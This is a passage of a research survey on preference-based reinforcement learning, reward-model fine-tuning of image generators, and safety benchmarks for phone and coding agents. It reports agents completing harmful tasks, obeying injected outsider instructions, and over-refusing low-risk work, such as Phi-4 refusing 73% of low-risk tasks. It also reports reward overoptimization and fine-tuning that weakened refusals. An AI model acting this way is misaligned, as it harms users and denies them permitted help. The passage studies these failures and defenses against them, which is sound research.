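PEBBLE's stored experience contains any number of segment pairs that nobody has labelled. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use the reward model's own predictions as labels for some of them. If the model gives one segment a probability above a threshold τ, they treat that segment as the winner, a pseudo-label, and add the pair to the training loss:

L_total = L(labelled pairs) + λ · L(unlabelled pairs with P > τ)

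They set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 or 0.999. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two totals must then differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, so the method uses only lopsided comparisons. They also crop each pair of segments to a shorter random length, starting at different points, and keep the original label. This assumes a person would judge the cropped clips the same way, which fails if the crop removes the moment a robot falls over.

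On a window-opening task with a simulated teacher, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. Both additions helped in a separate test on the two-legged walker, with the largest gains at 50 or 100 comparisons. A confident prediction can still be wrong, as with the classifiers in Lee's earlier work, and using it as a pseudo-label can reinforce the error. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 hurt performance.

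Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement among the reward models to decide where the agent should go. Their method, RUNE, trains the agent on

r_total = r_mean + β_t · r_std

where r_mean and r_std are the mean and standard deviation of the reward models' predictions. Disagreement suggests that the teacher has said little about similar behaviour, so the agent earns a bonus for trying it and producing clips to ask about. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the bonus is initially only 0.012. It mostly matters when the predicted rewards of two actions are close.

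With 10,000 comparisons on the sweeping task, RUNE raised the average final success rate from 80% to 100%. With 5,000 comparisons on the door-unlocking task, the rate rose from 66% to 80%, but this could easily be chance, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were about 40 points. In *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that such a bonus doesn't guarantee deep exploration in long tasks with many possible states. They instead steer the policy directly towards trajectories the teacher preferred.

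An outside comparison was less favourable to RUNE than to SURF. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) followed B-Pref's protocol with a perfect simulated teacher and ten runs per condition. Their method, REED, also trains the reward model to predict what happens next, so it learns from every step the agent takes, not just from labelled pairs. The table gives each method's average return over training as a fraction of the return SAC achieved with the true reward. The REED column is for the version with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to pick the true next state from several candidates.

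| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
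| Button pressing | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Button pressing | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Sweeping | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

RUNE nearly doubled PEBBLE's score on four-legged walking with 500 comparisons but lowered it on running and button pressing, and it did not improve the average score. Unlike the original paper's measure, this one penalizes an agent that learns slowly even if it eventually succeeds. The results also come from researchers with a rival method to promote. Still, they tested all the methods on the same tasks with the published settings, and their results are a good reason to doubt that RUNE's bonus helps in general. The tests gave more support to SURF's advantage, mainly when labels were scarce.

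Lee co-authored four other methods in 2021 that use similar techniques. RE3 rewards exploration by nearest-neighbour distance, as PEBBLE does, but measures it in the features of a randomly initialized network, which makes it practical for camera images. SUNRISE uses ensemble disagreement, as RUNE does, but its ensemble estimates Q instead of the reward. Skill Preferences uses human comparisons both to extract reusable skills from recorded data and to choose which to use in a new task. A method for moving from offline to online learning combines stored experience with an ensemble of pessimistic Q-estimates, so that an agent trained on fixed data doesn't start out overestimating the value of actions missing from that data.

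### Rewards that depend on history

The standard model adds up the rewards of individual steps with equal weight. People probably don't judge clips this way, since one memorable moment can decide the matter and its meaning may depend on what came before. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace each segment's total in the Bradley-Terry formula with

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

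Here the reward r_t depends on the segment up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the entire segment, and the weights add up to one. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes both the rewards and the weights.

Suppose one robot walks well for two steps and then falls, with rewards of 1, 1 and −2, while another shuffles along for three steps with a reward of −0.5 at each. If the rewards are simply added, the robot that fell scores higher, with 0 against −1.5. If the model instead gives the first robot's steps weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, that robot's score becomes −1.4. The shuffling robot scores −0.5 under any weights that sum to 1, so it now ranks higher.

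Kim and colleagues tested the model on comparisons they labelled themselves. Each dataset needed between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, which took ten minutes or less for most datasets and an hour or two for the rest. The agents learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. When a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate mazes, the average score was 49.4 with the new model, 20.2 with the standard one and 58.8 with the task's true reward. On locomotion tasks the scores were 83.7, 62.4 and 84.4, in the same order. On manipulation tasks the new model's advantage was small, at 74.7 against 72.8. In two maze clips, the weights spiked at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The agent also learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. It failed to do so with the standard model, which makes sense because a reward based only on the current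 step can't depend on how many rotations the agent has already made.

The same experiments exposed a weakness in B-Pref, which Lee had helped design. On some of the easier tasks, the older reward models did better with simulated teachers than with people, so a benchmark with only simulated teachers would have overrated them. Kim and colleagues compared the human and simulated answers directly and found high disagreement on every task. In the mazes, a person could see that a robot was heading the right way, but the simulated teacher's answers didn't reflect this. None of B-Pref's faulty teachers reproduces that kind of disagreement, because they all distort the benchmark's reward, whereas a person may be judging by something the reward leaves out.

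Kim and colleagues provided the human labels themselves because crowd workers' labels can be noisy and training the workers takes effort. This avoids careless answers, but it doesn't show how well the model would learn from the ordinary users preference learning is meant to serve.

### Doing without a separate reward model

PEBBLE and B-Pref became common starting points for other researchers. RIME builds on PEBBLE's procedure, and Metcalf and colleagues used B-Pref's code, tasks and teachers. More recently, researchers have questioned whether a separate reward model is necessary.

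Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also begin with a phase that has no task reward, but theirs uses a fixed dataset. From it they learn two functions, F and B, and a policy that takes a task vector z as an extra input. B(s, a) describes a state and action by a list of numbers, and F predicts which of these descriptions the agent will encounter later. Together they give the value of an action for any task z directly:

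Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀ z

A person's comparisons then only have to determine z, which typically has a few hundred components. With F and B held fixed, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of z, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A policy for each new z already exists, whereas PEBBLE has to relabel its stored experience and train the policy further every time the reward model changes. The existing policy may be poor, however, because the initial training has to cover all tasks and not just the one the person wants. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the comparisons to fine-tune F and B.

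They report better results than earlier offline methods on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks, often with far fewer labels, and say that the method still works well when some labels are wrong. In a test on two walker tasks, they fitted an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and used it to choose z. The model's predictions clustered in the middle of the range, and the agent did much worse than when z was chosen using the true reward.

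Choosing z still amounts to choosing a reward, because the derivation assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the components of B(s, a), and under the paper's conditions each choice of weights corresponds to exactly one z. The set of possible rewards is much smaller than the set a neural network could represent. This restriction is useful with few comparisons, since there are fewer wrong rewards to fit. It becomes a problem if the person cares about something that B doesn't capture, and changing z alone can't fix that.

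## Fine-tuning image generators and agents, and its side effects

Unlike the robots in Lee's preference-learning experiments, which started with no skills, an image generator or language model already has many, and fine-tuning it for a narrower purpose can damage some of them. Lee and his co-authors have encountered this problem with both kinds of model since 2023.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of it at each of a few dozen steps until a clear picture remains. It learns to do this by training on real images with added noise.

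### Human labels for images

Image generators in early 2023 often got simple instructions wrong, such as how many dogs to draw. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They combined 25 objects with various numbers, colours and backgrounds into about 2,700 prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and generated 27,528 images. Two people labelled the images as good or bad matches for their prompts, skipping about 5%. They approved 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts.

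A reward model r(x, z) then learned to predict the label y, which is 1 for a good match between image x and prompt z and 0 for a bad one. Its training loss is

E[(y − r(x, z))²] + λ · L_match

L_match comes from an additional task. For each image that the labellers approved, a program wrote altered prompts, such as "blue dog" for "red dog", and the reward model was trained to pick out the original. Its probability for each prompt is a softmax over the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares prompts instead of clips. Each approval therefore also teaches the model which descriptions don't fit the image. On prompts with objects absent from the labelled data, the reward model predicted people's choices between two images about 80% of the time. It did better than CLIP, a pre-trained model that measures how well images and text match.

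The last stage fine-tunes the generator to minimize

E_gen[−r(x, z) log p(x|z)] + β · E_pre[−log p(x|z)]

where p(x|z) is the probability of generating image x from prompt z. The first average is over images from the original generator, weighted by reward, so an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second is over 625,000 images from the pre-training data and helps to preserve the generator's general skills.

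Nine raters compared images from the original and fine-tuned models on 120 prompts. In half the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. On image quality, at least seven preferred the original in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Fine-tuning raised a standard measure of distance from real photographs, on which lower is better, from 13.97 to 16.76, or to 26.59 when the team used only the labelled images. Some of the fine-tuned model's images had garish colours or duplicated objects, and its images for a given prompt were sometimes less varied. Lee and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the labellers had mainly judged whether an image matched its prompt.

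Selecting images with the reward model achieved most of the improvement in prompt matching without any fine-tuning. When the team generated 16 images with the original model and kept the four with the highest rewards, at least seven raters thought these matched the prompt better than four random ones in 46% of comparisons, and quality did not suffer. Against this method, the fine-tuned model won on matching by 20% to 10% but lost on quality by 3% to 20%. Selection takes more computing every time someone uses the system, but it avoids the loss of quality from fine-tuning.

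### DPOK

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of images teaches a generator to imitate the best images it could already produce. In *DPOK*, a NeurIPS paper that Lee co-authored, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) instead had the generator produce new images throughout training and scored those. They treated denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the diffusion model. Every step has zero reward except the last, when a reward model scores the finished image.

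The gradient of the expected reward is then

E[r(x₀, z) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, z)]

where x₀ is the finished image, xₜ is the image with t denoising steps left, and θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the algorithm generates images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high-scoring ones more likely.

A generator trained only on this signal may lose its original skills while learning to please the reward model. DPOK therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model p_pre, and minimizes the average over prompts of

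−α · E[r(x₀, z)] + β · Σₜ E[KL(p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, z) ‖ p_pre(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, z))]

The weights α and β balance the reward against the penalty. The penalty sums the KL divergence between the two models at each step. This sum is easy to compute and is an upper bound on the divergence between the models' distributions of finished images, which would be the ideal penalty but can't be calculated directly because those distributions have no formula. Both models use the same fixed noise variance at each step, so each KL term is the squared distance between their predictions, divided by twice that variance. The algorithm omits one term of the exact gradient to reduce computation.

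Fan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, giving both methods 20,000 images per prompt, a KL penalty and the same reward model, ImageReward, which was trained on a large set of human judgements. They trained on four prompts separately, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both quality and how well they matched the prompt. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes.

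They also trained on many prompts at once. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from one collection and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 from another, while a separate score for visual appeal hardly changed. The ImageReward gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the model was trained to raise that score and tested on the same prompts. The human ratings are better evidence, but they cover only four prompts.

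### When the reward model is wrong

When the reward model scores new images during training, its scores can become less reliable, because the changing generator may produce images unlike any that people labelled. Reward overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or started to fall.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, first measured how well existing reward models agree with people. Their benchmark has 27,500 images from 550 prompts, with three human judgements per image. On counting prompts, ImageReward had an AUROC of only 65.7% for telling good matches between image and prompt from bad ones. The best existing model, PickScore, reached 73.1%.

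Their remedy, TextNorm, scores an image against the requested prompt z₀ and a set of similar prompts z₁ to z_m with different meanings:

s(x, z₀) = exp(r(x, z₀)/τ) / (exp(r(x, z₀)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(x, zⱼ)/τ))

The sum runs over the m contrasting prompts, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in reward affect the score. Suppose the request is for two dogs, the only contrasting prompt is for three dogs, and τ is 1. An image with rewards of 2.0 for two dogs and 1.9 for three gets a score of 0.52, because the two rewards are nearly equal. An image with rewards of 2.0 and 0 gets 0.88. The original reward would be 2.0 for both images.

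Like softmax confidence, the score depends only on differences, so rewards of −2 and −4 also give 0.88, even though the image may fit neither prompt well.

The full method combines normalized scores from ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts it subtracts a penalty when they disagree. In RUNE such disagreement was a reason to explore, but here nobody will answer further questions, so it makes sense to treat it as a warning. On counting prompts, the combination raised the AUROC to 80.7%. Over the whole benchmark, adding contrasting prompts written by a language model to PickScore raised the AUROC from 76.4% to 78.0%, and adding the second reward model brought a larger gain, to 82.2%. Random contrasting prompts lowered it to 64.1%.

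Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 with each reward. With supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm's images won about twice as many human comparisons on matching the prompt as they lost, and their quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, the advantage on matching was larger, but image quality was worse than with the other rewards. The researchers suspect this is because the annotators whose labels they used for tuning had mostly judged matching. The formula may also contribute, because if blur lowers an image's reward by the same amount on every prompt, the reduction cancels out of the score.

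TextNorm reduced one form of overoptimization, in which images score well without matching the prompt, but allowed another, in which they match the prompt but look worse. When a reward omits something important, such as image quality, a stronger optimizer does more harm. These experiments all used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they don't show how severe the problem is in current image generators.

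### Agents that control a phone

At KAIST, Lee's group also studies language models that act as agents. In *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), group member Juyong Lee, with Hahm and colleagues, tested whether agents that operate an Android phone notice when a task could cause harm. The benchmark originally had 80 tasks, and a revised version for the AAAI 2026 conference has 250. The tasks run on simulated phones with 13 apps, including messaging, banking and social media.

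Some tasks come in pairs with the same instruction. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a photo over Bluetooth, and the photo is harmless in one version but contains credit card details in the other. People rated how severe the risks were, and the team used their ratings to sort everyday tasks into 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk ones. A good agent completes the low-risk tasks and refuses the high-risk ones or asks the user for consent, which counts as a refusal. Without the low-risk tasks, an agent could look safe because it refused everything or lacked the skill to complete the harmful tasks.

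GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, but it also completed 60% of the high-risk ones and refused 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 73% of the low-risk tasks and refused 64% of the high-risk ones. Phi-4, a smaller model, refused slightly more high-risk tasks, 67%, but also refused 73% of the low-risk ones and completed only 3% of them. GPT-5 had the best balance. No agent in this test refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. The other 50 tasks test indirect prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains instructions from an outsider. GPT-4o resisted three of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro eight and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

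An agent may fail to act on a risk that its underlying model can recognize. When the team showed GPT-4o the risky content and asked it to classify the danger, it identified a risk in 92% of cases, but as an agent it handled only 36% safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified a risk in 92% of cases and handled 66% safely as an agent. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no such gap.

Adding safety guidelines alone to GPT-4o's prompt raised its refusals of high-risk tasks from 6% to 10%. When it also had to write down the possible dangers before each action, it refused 36%, and its success on low-risk tasks fell only from 84% to 82%. On high-risk tasks without images, OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, refused 61% without this prompting and 86% with it. But o1 took about 18 to 25 seconds per step on high-risk tasks, compared with under five for GPT-4o.

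*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a more structured way to think ahead. The model draws a diagram of the outside facts relevant to a task, the choices open to the agent and the goals they affect, with arrows from causes to effects. A program checks the diagram for structural errors such as loops. The agent consults a text version before acting and can update it after each step.

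With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the high-risk phone tasks. On a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o refused 47% of the tasks, up from 31% with an ordinary safety prompt, but it still completed 42%. The method also reduced success on low-risk phone tasks by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading text messages. Some users would find these requests annoying and others would want them, so not all of this loss is a failure.

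### Harmless training, harmful results

Developers often fine-tune language models on examples of agents completing ordinary tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that this can make the models more likely to carry out harmful tasks, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned models on web navigation or coding and tested them on separate sets of harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

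| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
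| GPT-4o mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to a loss of safety, but part of the increase probably comes from greater competence. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, yet completed far more of them. Before fine-tuning they could do little on the web, so some of their apparent safety was likely an inability to complete the tasks. The evidence that fine-tuning weakened refusals is stronger for Llama and the coding agents, although GPT-4o mini's refusals barely changed. The figures also vary somewhat between the paper's experiments. In another experiment, the fine-tuned Llama web agent completed 76% of the harmful tasks and refused none.

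Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it was much more likely to begin its responses with words that started the task. When the researchers forced its responses to open with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

Prefix INjection Guard (PING) searches for a better prefix. A language model such as GPT-4o proposes five prefixes per round for 20 rounds. The algorithm scores each one on a few tasks by adding the share of harmless tasks completed to the share of harmful tasks refused. The best prefixes so far can serve as examples for the next round, and the algorithm finally selects the one with the highest score. On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points. The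 results varied a lot between models, with Gemini refusing 70% of harmful coding tasks under PING and Llama refusing 36%.

PING doesn't change the model's weights, so it relies on refusal skills that survive fine-tuning. There is some evidence that they do, because a simple classifier on the Llama agent's internal activations still reacted strongly to words such as "hacking tools" in requests that the agent went on to carry out. As with the phone agents, the model's activations contained the relevant information, but it did not determine what the agent did.

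Later work suggests that fine-tuning can affect some safety measures differently from others. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that all its fine-tuned models declined similarly on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and other general safety concerns, but differed clearly in how harmfully they behaved as agents. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies a related effect, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Models learned the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared, so stopping early avoided much of it. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early would also be easy to try in agentic fine-tuning, though harmless training data may cause problems in a different way.

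### Refusal or limited permissions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, think refusal is the wrong basis for agent safety. A chatbot's harmful answer is harmful because of what it contains, so withholding it prevents the harm. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorized it, which the command itself does not reveal. They want an agent to satisfy three conditions: it does what the user intended, obeys no outsider's instructions, and stays within the authority it has. They write the last condition as

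auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. An agent that needs one folder but uses a tool with access to the whole account violates this condition even if it completes the task. A score based only on refusing or complying would count that as a success. Li and Zhao therefore want a separate program to check each proposed action against the user's permissions, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person.

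Li and Zhao cite evidence that models trained to resist injected instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without this training. That is a serious problem for such training, but PING and Causal Influence Prompting work without retraining and reduce performance on harmless tasks much less. Li and Zhao also claim that the model never receives the information needed to judge an action. This is too strong for many of the phone tasks, where the danger was visible on the screen and GPT-4o could identify it when asked.

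Permission limits would help most when an outsider messages the agent telling it to sell the user's shares, because the user never authorized a sale. They would help less with the photo of a credit card, because the user did ask the agent to share it. A permission system could catch that only if it also inspected the photo or someone had already written a rule about card details. Li and Zhao themselves say that how to specify authority for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem.
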